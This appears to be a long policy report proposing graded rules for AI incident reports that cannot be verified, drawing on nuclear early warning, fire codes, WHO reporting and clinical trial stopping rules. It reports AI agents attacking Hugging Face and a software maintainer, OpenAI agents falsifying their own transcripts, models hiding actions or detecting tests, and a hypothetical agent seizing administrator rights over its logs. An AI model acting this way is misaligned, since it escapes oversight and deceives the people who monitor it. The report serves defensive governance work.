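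An existing disaster system helps because officials already know who calls whom. But a severity level is useful for a doubtful report only if responders can also grade how credible they find the report, because a rumored level-one catastrophe calls for different actions than a confirmed one.

Zhang and colleagues note that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require safety frameworks like those of Western developers, in which protections depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. They compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already works this way, with "yellow lines" that call for extra oversight and "red lines" that can stop a release. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, these lines are little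 help with a claim about what a model has already done.

### Criteria for an international response

RAND's 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies, by Somani and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect loss of control, and that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. It also suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting. The states and the EU have since acted more on reporting than on thresholds.

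Gomez and colleagues tried to supply thresholds in their proposal, which reflects the law as of April 2026. They assess an incident against eight criteria in sequence and reach one of three results. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A few kinds of event, including AI help with weapons of mass destruction, lead to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm.

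They give three reasons for acting that early: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is probable if nobody acts, and no single organization can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but not what the thief has done with them. This is a good argument for dropping the requirement of confirmed harm from laws like SB 53. But it assumes that the developer has observed the theft and is uncertain only about the harm, whereas the theft itself is in doubt when the Friday message arrives.

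The proposal makes it harder to act under that kind of doubt. Its first criterion is whether AI helped cause the incident, and assessors record how confident they are. The team tested the criteria on ten cases, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. They discarded that case because nobody had confirmed that the accused had used AI, and he already had some knowledge of toxicology. Since causation comes first, the case never reached the criterion on weapons, which would have escalated it at once.

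The team may have been right to discard this case, since the police had already stopped the plot and other governments had little left to do. But the order of the criteria would also lead it to discard a case in which the plot was still in progress. In another of the ten cases, an AI agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The team issued an alert even though nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The criteria can therefore handle a case when the AI system responsible is unknown, but not when it is unclear whether AI was involved. A fourth result, "unresolved", would let governments keep such a case open and share it with other countries that might have the missing evidence.

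## How do older warning systems deal with alarms that may be false?

Missile-warning officers, fire engineers, epidemiologists, emergency managers and the statisticians who monitor drug trials have worked for decades under rules for alarms that may be false, and real cases have tested most of those rules. Some of what they learned would help an AI company that receives an incident report it can't verify, but some depends on conditions that AI companies don't have.

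### Nuclear early warning

During the Cold War, a Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine would have taken less. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how officers at four command posts decided whether an attack was real. They held as many as three kinds of conference call, each with more senior people than the one before.

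| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | 147 about possible threats, and 3,703 routine ones |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None, then or earlier |

Duty officers evaluated the data from doubtful signals in a first conference, which ended when the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, judged whether there was a threat to North America. Nearly all the signals went no further. A threat assessment conference could order steps to help American forces survive an attack, such as preparing aircraft for takeoff. Only the president could order a nuclear strike.

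The main safeguard was a second kind of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars later tracked the missile itself. Something that caused a false alarm in a heat sensor, such as an unusual reflection, was unlikely to cause one in a radar as well.

On October 3, 1979, a radar also caused a false alarm when it misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. He later said the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

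The best-documented test of the system came at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, when displays at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles approaching. The number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes the command had ordered its crews to start their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), that the command started engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape a real attack, and the crews could switch the engines off if the alarm was false.

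Officers doubted the displays almost at once because the satellites and radars showed no missiles, the command posts had different missile counts on their screens, and the counts didn't follow the pattern of a real attack. A faulty 46-cent chip was putting 2s where there should have been 0s.

The procedure then made the incident worse. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for takeoff whenever such a conference was called, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. An AI company could have the same problem if it opened a formal emergency review to dispel a rumor and a regulator took the review as a sign of danger.

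People still disagree about how dangerous these false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarizes the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been worse.

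Sagan's argument is hard to dismiss, because the officers' calm depended on sensors that contradicted the computer. Senior officials were less able to judge the warning. According to Robert Gates, a White House staff member at the time, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from telling the president about a reported attack by 2,200 missiles when an aide called to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive dates the call to November 9, 1979, when simulated attack data got into NORAD's live displays. NORAD's officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

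PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes a Soviet false alarm on September 26, 1983, to a newly introduced satellite system. The system registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false before ground radars could have shown whether he was right. He distrusted the new system and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. His second reason was a belief about American strategy that could have been wrong. An engineer who doubts a report of an escaped AI model has even less to go on, because nobody knows what a typical escape looks like.

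AI companies could copy the ladder of conferences fairly easily, allowing duty staff to take only reversible steps. They could also copy the second kind of sensor. A network monitor that measures how much data leaves the building is as different from a monitor that reads a model's transcripts as a radar is from a heat sensor. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who determined whether the country was under attack to be separate from those who responded. At an AI company, the executive who would lose revenue from a suspension would therefore not decide how credible the report is.

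### Fire alarms that sound by default

Most fire alarms in the United States sound within ten seconds of a detector's signal. But the national fire alarm code lets some buildings use a "positive alarm sequence", which gives trained staff a short time to look for a fire before everyone has to leave. Rietz (2017), in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*, explains the version in the 2016 code:

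1. A detector sends a signal to the control panel.
2. Staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge it. If nobody does, the general alarm sounds.
3. If someone acknowledges it, staff have 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system.
4. If they don't reset it in time, or another detector also sends a signal, the general alarm sounds.

The staff can therefore delay the alarm by at most three minutes and 15 seconds, and if they do nothing, people evacuate. Rietz suggests using the sequence in a theater, because stage smoke can set off a detector during a performance. The theater could switch back to immediate alarms when the building is empty.

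The code also allows presignal notification, in which the general alarm can wait until a person decides to sound it, with no time limit. Rietz writes that its use is extremely limited because a delay during a real fire could be disastrous. Such a delay occurred in April 2019 at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, where the detection system relied on staff to find a fire before anyone called the fire brigade. A guard went to check the wrong attic, and about half an hour passed before the call. Under a rule like the American one, firefighters would have been called while the guard was still looking.

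In some buildings, the alarm sounds only after two detectors are triggered. The code then requires detectors to be spaced at no more than 0.7 times the normal distance, so that a real fire reaches two of them soon enough. Similarly, an AI company that requires two independent sources before it acts should add monitors, or it will miss more real dangers. Rietz also notes that the code doesn't let designers add one delay to another, and that a detector with frequent false alarms should be repaired rather than given a longer delay, which would only hide the fault.

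Of the five systems' rules, this default is the easiest to apply to AI. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for severe alerts already works similarly. But a guard can usually rule out a fire by walking to the right room, whereas for an AI incident report that nobody can resolve in time, the time limit will nearly always expire and the default action will go ahead. That action therefore has to be one the company can take often, like blocking a model's outside connections. A company that automatically withdrew a widely used model after every unresolved report would soon abandon the rule.

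A building's owner also needs a detailed response plan and official approval to introduce the delay allowed by a positive alarm sequence (NFPA Journal, 2022). An AI company that wants time to investigate before acting could likewise have to justify the length of its delay to a regulator.

### Disease outbreaks and unofficial reports

During an outbreak, the government with the best information may have reasons to keep quiet, since news of a disease can stop trade and travel. SARS began spreading in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. Two years later, countries agreed on new rules in the WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005).

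Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets the WHO consider reports from sources other than governments, such as doctors or newspapers. Before acting on one, it must consult the country concerned and try to verify the report. Under Article 10, the country must reply to the WHO's request, or at least acknowledge it, within 24 hours, and provide whatever public health information it has. If the country then rejects the WHO's offer to work together on the outbreak, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough.

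Countries must also report dangerous outbreaks themselves, within 24 hours of assessing the information, according to the amended text published by the Council of the European Union. A government could gain time by assessing slowly, much as a company can under California's SB 53. An annex to the Regulations partly addresses this problem by requiring countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

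On December 31, 2019, WHO staff noticed online reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. They asked China to verify the reports on January 1, and China replied on January 3, after the deadline set by the rules. The WHO's first public notice, on January 5, repeated the Chinese investigators' finding that there was no evidence of significant transmission between people. The request produced confirmation of the outbreak within days, but also false reassurance about transmission between people, which mattered most.

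Britain's procedure for reporting diseases to the WHO handles uncertainty better than most AI rules do. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires officials to notify the WHO within 24 hours of confirming a case of certain diseases. If they strongly suspect a case but laboratory confirmation is delayed or impossible, they may still discuss it with the WHO. AI companies could similarly share unconfirmed reports without formally declaring an incident.

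A right to demand verification would have been useful in July 2026, when Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. On the day the company announced the attack, an authority with the WHO's powers could have sent the attackers' network addresses and the list of stolen credentials to every leading developer and required a first reply within 24 hours. OpenAI would have had to check whether the agents were its own, though it might not have recognized them that quickly.

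The WHO's power is weak because it can't fine a country or inspect a hospital without permission, but it can warn other countries. No AI body can do this internationally. If one could, a company would have some reason to answer a report before its customers heard about it from someone else.

### Clinical trials and early evidence

Researchers running a long drug trial usually check the results several times before it ends, because they shouldn't keep giving patients a placebo if the drug clearly works. But each additional check raises the risk of a false alarm. If a drug had no effect and researchers applied the usual 5% significance test at five equally spaced checks, they would wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

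In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed stopping boundaries that keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. They measured the difference between the drug and placebo groups in standard errors, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. With five looks at the data, the boundary at look k is about 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors.

| Look | Share of the data | Boundary, in standard errors | Chance of a result this extreme at that look if the drug does nothing |
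|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The first boundary is so strict because an early result comes from few patients and can easily change. Demanding very strong evidence early also uses up little of the 5% allowance for error, so researchers can use a nearly ordinary test at the end.

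The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used boundaries of this kind, with seven planned looks at the data. Its 3,837 patients received either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that slows the heart. At the second look, in October 1979, the difference in deaths was 2.24 standard errors. That would have passed an ordinary test, which requires 1.96, but the boundary was 3.86, so the trial continued. At the sixth look, in October 1981, the difference was 2.82 and the boundary 2.23, and the trial stopped nine months early. About 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on the placebo. The result was convincing, but some patients in the placebo group probably died because the trial continued.

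AI companies have the same problem with repeated checks. If a team checks a model's logs every hour, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. The team should set a stricter limit for each check than it would for a single check.

However, the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries are strictest early on, which is wrong for most emergencies. In the bank case, a suspension could prevent less harm with every hour that passed, so the company needed less evidence to act early than to act late. Many trials make a similar distinction by requiring less evidence to stop when a drug seems to hurt people than when it seems to help. Strict early boundaries would make more sense for decisions that are hard to reverse and can wait for more data, such as permanently withdrawing a model that the company has already suspended.

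### Public alerts and how to cancel them

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned people across the state, by phone, television and radio, that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message ended "This is not a drill." *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reports that federal investigators traced the mistake to a surprise exercise at a change of shift. The recording that started the exercise included the word "exercise" several times, but also, by mistake, "this is not a drill". An officer who heard only the second phrase picked the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt, which sent the alert without requiring anyone else's approval.

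| Time | What officials did |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Sent the alert |
| 8:09 | Told the governor it was false |
| 8:12 | Stopped the alert from repeating, which sent no correction to people who had already seen it |
| 8:20 | Posted a correction on social media |
| 8:24 | The governor shared the correction, after a delay because he didn't know his Twitter password |
| 8:30 | Called FEMA, the federal emergency agency, about the right category for a correction |
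| 8:45 | Sent the correction to phones, televisions and radios |

For at least 36 of the 38 minutes, then, officials knew the alert was false but had no way to tell everyone who had received it. A missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive. The state's own review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), found that the delay happened mainly because there was no system for responding to a false alert. Staff had to create the correction during the confusion, and their checklist didn't tell them to call the agency's press officer. FEMA later said the state had never needed its approval to retract the alert, according to PBS's *FEMA says Hawaii didn't need approval to retract missile alert*.

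Hawaii then wrote a correction template and required two people to approve every alert and test. The second approval could delay a real warning, but it makes sense because nobody can take back a message that a million people have read. Cutting an AI model's network connection doesn't need a second approval, because an engineer can restore it.

Even a quick cancellation can fail to stop a police response, as happened at a Maryland high school. Baltimore County's schools use an AI system called Omnilert to search images from more than 7,000 cameras for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert raised an alert at Kenwood High School at 7:04 p.m. on October 20, and by 7:06 three safety officials, including one from the police department, had reviewed and canceled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's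 police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

A student told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The officers found an empty bag of Doritos. The reviewers had canceled the alert in two minutes, but principals also received Omnilert's notifications "for awareness", and nothing stopped a principal from passing on a canceled alert. The police received it as a new report, which was more alarming than the original alert about only an object in an image.

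AI companies and governments therefore need a rule for canceling an alarm as well as one for acting on it. The rule should specify who may cancel and on what evidence. The correction should go to everyone who received the alarm, through the same channels. Anyone repeating the alarm should first have to check whether someone has canceled it. Lutnick's June 2026 order had no such provision.

Staff should also verify who sent a cancellation, because someone who wanted a company to ignore a real attack could forge an all-clear, just as hackers have forged alarms on sirens and news feeds. A cancellation shouldn't silence later alarms. Under the fire code, for example, a signal from another detector restarts an alarm that staff have silenced.

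### Tests that turned into alarms

Tests caused several of these false alarms. Hawaii's software used the same screen and login for tests and real alerts. In November 1979, data from a test of NORAD's own computers reached its live displays. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of money. On June 6, 1980, three days after the chip failed, engineers ran the live system in the same way to reproduce the fault. It recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

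NORAD then got a test facility away from its headquarters. It also changed the messages it constantly sent to check its communication lines. Those messages had used the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so a single fault could turn a routine check into a false attack warning.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend incident drills for AI developers, and companies should run them, but a realistic drill can lead to false reports. An employee who doesn't know about the drill might photograph a terminal that seems to show a model escaping, and the company may then receive the photo as evidence of a real incident. Companies could identify such reports much more easily if they marked every drill message, kept a private calendar of exercises and ran the exercises on separate systems. They should still check the calendar against the network records, since a real attack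 could happen during a drill.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All five systems rely on experience that AI companies lack. American officers had held thousands of conferences about strange signals and had recorded the heat of many Soviet missile launches. Fire engineers can burn things in a laboratory to see how a detector reacts. A trial's designers can calculate how often results will cross a boundary by chance alone, because they assign patients to groups at random. An AI company has almost no past cases from which to estimate how often screenshots that appear to show a model escaping are genuine.

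The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* tries to adapt the methods that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It proposes seven signs to watch for, such as deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs have appeared only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 3 includes a consistent pattern of them, and level 4 includes widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system. The Institute wrote that there was not yet hard evidence that people could lose control of AI. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided some, but one famous case is a poor basis for estimating how often reports are true.

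These levels describe the general state of AI, so a duty officer can't use them to tell whether a particular message is genuine. They might help her choose a starting probability, because a report of an escape is more believable if several companies have recently confirmed similar events. But this depends on companies disclosing their incidents, and if they stop, the warning level may stay low while the danger grows.

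Companies can hold back in this way because the party accused in an AI incident report often owns the sensors. The United States didn't need Soviet permission to watch for Soviet missiles. In drug trials, an independent board usually sees the early results while the drug's maker does not. A building's owner controls the fire detectors, but has little to gain from letting the building burn, and inspectors can test them. The WHO's position is the most like an AI regulator's, and in January 2020 it had to rely on what China chose to tell it. A 24-hour deadline like the WHO's would make AI companies answer sooner, but someone outside the company would still need access to the logs to check the answer.

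The largest difference from older systems is that an AI system may itself produce the evidence used to check an alarm. A fire can destroy a detector but can't falsify its readings. The Institute lists research findings that models can conceal their actions, fabricate data and change their behavior when they detect a test, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in July 2026. Two monitors that read the same transcript are therefore closer to one sensor than to independent sensors like the satellite and the radar. A model that recognized a drill might also behave well throughout and leave the company too confident in its defenses.

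Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers who had handled the June 1980 alarms so well could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. In 1980, such data would have preceded a real attack only through an unlucky coincidence or the work of a very capable enemy. An AI agent with access to a company's monitoring system could generate the erroneous data, and staff who had spent the evening clearing false alerts might mistake a real one for another fault.

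## What would a workable set of rules contain?

Published proposals contain many of the parts of a workable set of rules, but they mostly address confirmed dangers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early and detailed proposal from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how a developer can restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous after its release. Later work and the events of 2026 fill some of the gaps. The rest of what this section proposes, including most of the time limits below, is inference.

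### The 2023 framework and what came after it

A deployment correction is a restriction on a model that people are already using. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds, which a developer can combine:

1. Block particular users, or admit only approved ones.
2. Limit how much people can use the model.
3. Weaken or remove an ability, for example by filtering its answers.
4. Forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones.
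5. Shut the model down.

One recommendation is to set thresholds in advance, with a low bar for gentle measures such as filtering and a high bar for a shutdown. In the accompanying example, an AI company has demonstrable evidence that someone is using its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting and decides to let only safety-critical customers keep the model. Everyone else gets the previous version until engineers have fixed the problem.

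Someone who can't confirm or rule out a report has no demonstrable evidence. The framework sorts alerts into real incidents, approved activities such as security tests, and false alarms, but it has no category for an alert that staff can't classify in time. It does suggest temporary measures during an investigation, which are a starting point for such a category. The framework also applies only while the developer controls access to the model, so neither it nor the rules below can recall weights that anyone has already downloaded.

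*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that corrections depend on continuous logging. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes two kinds of response. Circuit breakers stop an accident automatically and are easy to reset, while escalation against an AI system resisting control needs deliberate authorization. He leaves verification out of his framework but argues that a response should still work when verification is poor, as it is in the cases these rules are for.

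A small working system shows that software can carry out such rules reliably. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built to handle security alerts on school networks. Fixed rules grade each alert by risk. The system puts low-risk sources on a watchlist, asks an administrator before acting on medium-risk ones, and can block high-risk ones at once if its policy permits. Blocks expire, and protected addresses are exempt. A language model can explain an alert but can't change its grade or the response.

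The fixed rules gave the intended result in all 30 borderline cases, and the system processed 100 queued alerts without an unintended block. But the alerts were simulated, and the experiment didn't test whether real alerts would be true.

### Four levels of response

In the table, more drastic actions require better evidence. At every level, the harm must also be large enough to justify the downsides of acting, which is the K/H test.

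| Level | Evidence needed | Action | Time to check | If the check is inconclusive | Who decides | When the action lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve | Any report that identifies a model and a rough time | Copy the logs to a machine the model can't reach | None; act at once | Keep the copies and leave the case open | Anyone on duty | After 90 days, unless a related report arrives |
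| 2. Restrict | One source with a claim that staff can check, or a severe alert from a monitor | Cut outside connections, or restrict the accounts or features involved | 30 minutes | Restrict | The duty officer | After 6 hours, unless new independent evidence arrives |
| 3. Suspend | Something that neither a forger nor the model could easily fake, and a probability above the action threshold | Suspend the model or the affected service | 6 hours, with the restrictions in place | Suspend, if the probability is still above the threshold | A safety executive with no responsibility for revenue, or a deputy | After 48 hours; outside investigators can extend it to 7 days |
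| 4. Withdraw | Corroboration from at least one source outside the developer's control | Withdraw the model or halt training | Until the suspension ends | Don't withdraw; restart with restrictions | A board committee, or a government agency with legal authority | After 30 days, unless the decider renews it after a hearing |

The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's rule for severe alerts, and the default of acting when time runs out comes from fire alarms. The 30-day limit at level 4 comes from the American law on surface mines. The six-hour and 48-hour figures match the bank case, and the seven-day and 90-day figures are guesses. A company should replace these numbers with its own, since a block may disrupt some products more than others.

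The default reverses at level 4, which is also an inference. Before that point, waiting leaves a possibly dangerous model running. Once the company has suspended the model, waiting is much less dangerous, and a forger has the most to gain from provoking a withdrawal. One unresolved report can therefore keep a model offline for about a week at most.

Nobody should be able to prolong an action by repeating a report. Huynh and colleagues' system gives each alert a unique identifier so that the same alert can't create two tasks. A company can similarly refuse to renew a block when the same screenshots arrive from a new address.

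Several weak reports may deserve more attention together than separately. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period, as European rules require for computer failures at banks. A company could group unresolved reports in the same way and move the group up a level if the senders were independent.

### The supporting parts

O'Brien and colleagues recommend collecting reports from users, researchers, the press and incident databases. Digital signatures would let the duty officer quickly confirm that a message came from inside the company. Anonymous messages should still be able to reach levels 1 and 2. Companies also need to know whom to call in government. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents.

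Staff can preserve logs immediately only if they already know which ones to keep. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends that regulators specify what data developers must keep, and calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. NIST still describes evidence collection as future work, so for now each company has to write its own list. Based on the incidents of 2026, a reasonable list would start with network traffic, access to weights, changes to account permissions, and messages between agents.

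A workable set of rules would say who can act when the usual decision-maker is unavailable. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. An automatic limit shuts off most access, but the hijacking still affects the approved customers who can use the model. By five, the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive and head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without them.

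The framework also describes Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Levels 1 and 2 should work the same way. At level 3, the duty officer should decide if neither the executive nor the deputy answers within 15 minutes.

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, which EU rules don't require. A company should negotiate the terms of such an investigation before an incident happens. METR's investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, and OpenAI set its scope. A contract signed beforehand could give investigators access to the logs within a day, let them choose what to examine, and allow them to publish their conclusion.

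O'Brien and colleagues don't provide for an appeal. The mining law's five-day limit is too long for a 48-hour suspension, so appeals at level 3 would need an answer within 24 hours. The reviewer would decide whether the evidence met the standard when the decider acted. The action would continue during the appeal. Customers facing serious harm should be able to appeal too.

O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for restarting a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, ideally with testing by outsiders. Gruetzemacher adds that responders must eliminate the threat before they relax containment, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies elsewhere. After an unresolved report, nobody knows whether there is a threat or can prove that no copy exists, so a company that applied this standard to every such report might never restart anything. For levels 2 and 3, the company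 should instead have to show that its controls would now stop the event described in the report.

One person should also have the authority to approve the restart. O'Brien and colleagues note that AstraZeneca needed permission from regulators in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 vaccine trials after a pause.

Afterward, the company should publish a review. O'Brien and colleagues say it should explain the root cause and why earlier checks missed the problem, and GovAI wants someone to confirm that the developer has made the repairs. For unresolved reports, the review should also give the probability that the decider estimated at the time. It should also cover decisions not to act, since a company that published only its suspensions would hide the cases where it should have acted but didn't.

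### Drills that include fake reports

Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises, and several models already exist. CISA's first exercise on AI incidents with private companies lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI failure.

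If participants know that the danger in an exercise is real, they practice responding but not deciding whether to believe a report. A company could let its intake team practice that decision by sending it a mixture of fake reports and reports of incidents staged on a test system. The O'Brien framework doesn't include this suggestion, which is an inference from the forgeries and false alarms described earlier.

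Suppose the team receives ten fake reports and ten staged incidents in a year. It cancels the response to seven of the fake reports and one of the staged incidents, so it is seven times as likely to cancel when the report is false. In the bank case, overrides were worthwhile if this ratio was above about two. A team that canceled the response to six fake reports and four staged incidents would have a ratio of 1.5 and should follow the rule without overrides. Twenty reports are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but they are enough to identify a team that can't tell the difference at all.

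Some drills should use reports that staff can't confirm or rule out. The organizers would withhold the evidence and see whether staff restrict the model after 30 minutes or give themselves another half hour.

### First test: the anonymous screenshots

The Friday message about an escaped model arrives at 6:40 p.m. It identifies a model and a time, so the duty officer preserves the logs. The first screenshot shows an outside address, which staff can check, so the officer starts the 30-minute clock for level 2. They compare the company's record of who read the weights with the internet provider's traffic record.

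| What staff know by 7:10 | Response |
|---|---|
| Logs the model couldn't alter show no large transfer | Stay at level 1 |
| The data center team confirms a planned transfer | Stay at level 1 |
| Both records show a large transfer to an unapproved address | Cut connections and start the level 3 check |
| The internet provider hasn't answered | Cut connections until 1:10 a.m. |

The last outcome is quite likely on a Friday evening. The company can use the six hours to follow up with the provider and ask whoever runs the outside address to look for the files. If they find no new evidence, the block expires. Before reconnecting the model, engineers test whether their controls would stop a copy of the weights from leaving, and a failed test counts as new evidence.

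If the message was true, the company reconnects a model that escaped the night before and does nothing about the copy beyond that one inquiry. If the message was false, a stranger has disrupted a research team's evening with a doctored image. Both outcomes are uncomfortable but acceptable, because six hours offline does little harm to an unreleased model, and a longer shutdown would reward a forger without recovering an escaped copy.

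### Second test: the June 2026 jailbreak report

Under these rules, the clock would have started when Amazon first took its findings to Anthropic, before Jassy spoke to officials. Amazon's researchers had recorded their prompts, so Anthropic's staff could have tried them within 30 minutes and found that they worked. At level 2, Anthropic would have restricted the feature involved, perhaps by letting only vetted users ask Fable to repair insecure code.

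Working prompts also meet the first condition for level 3, since nobody can fake them, but they show only that the trick works. A suspension would have depended on how likely the trick was to give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Testers would have had six hours to run the same prompts on rival models. If they had found what Anthropic reported on June 30, Fable would have stayed online with a restricted feature. If the testers hadn't finished and still thought the danger likely enough, Anthropic would have suspended Fable for 48 hours.

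Anthropic might have disliked this answer because it could have lost its new product for a weekend over a finding that later looked unremarkable. Officials might have disliked it too, because nothing in the public record would have justified level 4. Mythos would therefore have stayed available, and Fable would have returned within about a week.

A six-hour comparison could also wrongly judge a dangerous jailbreak harmless, since it tests only what the researchers happened to produce. Mowshowitz proposed an experiment on flaws that only Mythos had been able to find, which would have taken longer. Outside investigators could have run it during an extended suspension, but only if the first comparison had left enough doubt to justify suspending Fable.

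### Third test: a monitor whose logs may be false

Suppose that at 2:10 on a Sunday morning a company's monitor reports that a coding agent has gained administrator rights on the server that stores the agent's transcripts. Staff immediately copy everything. The transcript shows several hours of ordinary programming.

Staff can't use the transcript to clear the agent, because the agent could have edited it. If an AI system could have altered a record, the rules should let staff use that record to raise the level of response but never to lower it. This rule is an inference from the falsified transcripts at OpenAI. For the same reason, a language model may help staff read the logs but, as in Huynh and colleagues' system, can't make the decision. At 2:40 the duty officer cuts the agent's connections.

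A separate account system, which the agent couldn't reach, confirms the administrator rights. That is enough evidence to start the level 3 check, and staff spend the next six hours looking for a traffic record that the agent couldn't have changed. Suppose they find that the traffic recorder used the same administrator accounts, which makes the check inconclusive. If the executive still puts the probability of serious harm above the action threshold, the company suspends every agent on that part of its network at 8:40.

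A company need not suspend customers' copies of the model on separate servers unless the evidence points to a fault in the model itself. But staff may not know how far the problem extends, and Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that companies in that position may suspend entire systems unnecessarily.

The company has stopped work even though there was no sign of harm, largely because it couldn't trust its records. A competitor with better logs and an equally dangerous model might have continued. This encourages companies to protect their logs, but it also tempts them to label fewer alerts "severe".

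The end of the week is a worse problem, because the agents go back to work if investigators find no outside corroboration, although on rebuilt servers and with fewer permissions. The better a model is at hiding what it did, the less likely investigators are to find the evidence needed for level 4. Lowering that standard would catch more such models, but it would also let a forger get any model taken out of use for a month. The restrictions on restarting are a compromise, and they could fail against a very capable model.

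### Should the company or the government decide?

O'Brien and colleagues leave this question open. The company has the logs and can act within minutes, but unlike officials, it loses revenue when a model stops.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that governments that improvise tend to act on thin evidence and political chance. Officials respond to what they happen to learn about, which leaves out whatever a developer hides. They also expect intelligence agencies or the military, which are inclined toward secrecy, to take over if civilian agencies lack expertise. They favor building up CAISI, the government's civilian testing center, before the next emergency.

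Their argument supports leaving the first three levels to the company, while letting the government order a suspension if the company misses its own deadlines or if officials have evidence the company hasn't seen. A government order should meet the same standard of evidence and lapse on the same schedule. Officials should have to give their reasons in writing, to a security-cleared reviewer if the evidence is secret.

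But a safety executive is an employee and may hesitate to suspend the company's main product. Each decision not to suspend should therefore go to the outside investigators the same day. Companies also have to be willing to call the government early. GovAI suggests testing safe harbors, which would protect developers from some penalties if they report promptly and candidly. This protection might reassure companies that saw what followed Amazon's report.

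### How much of the rule should be public?

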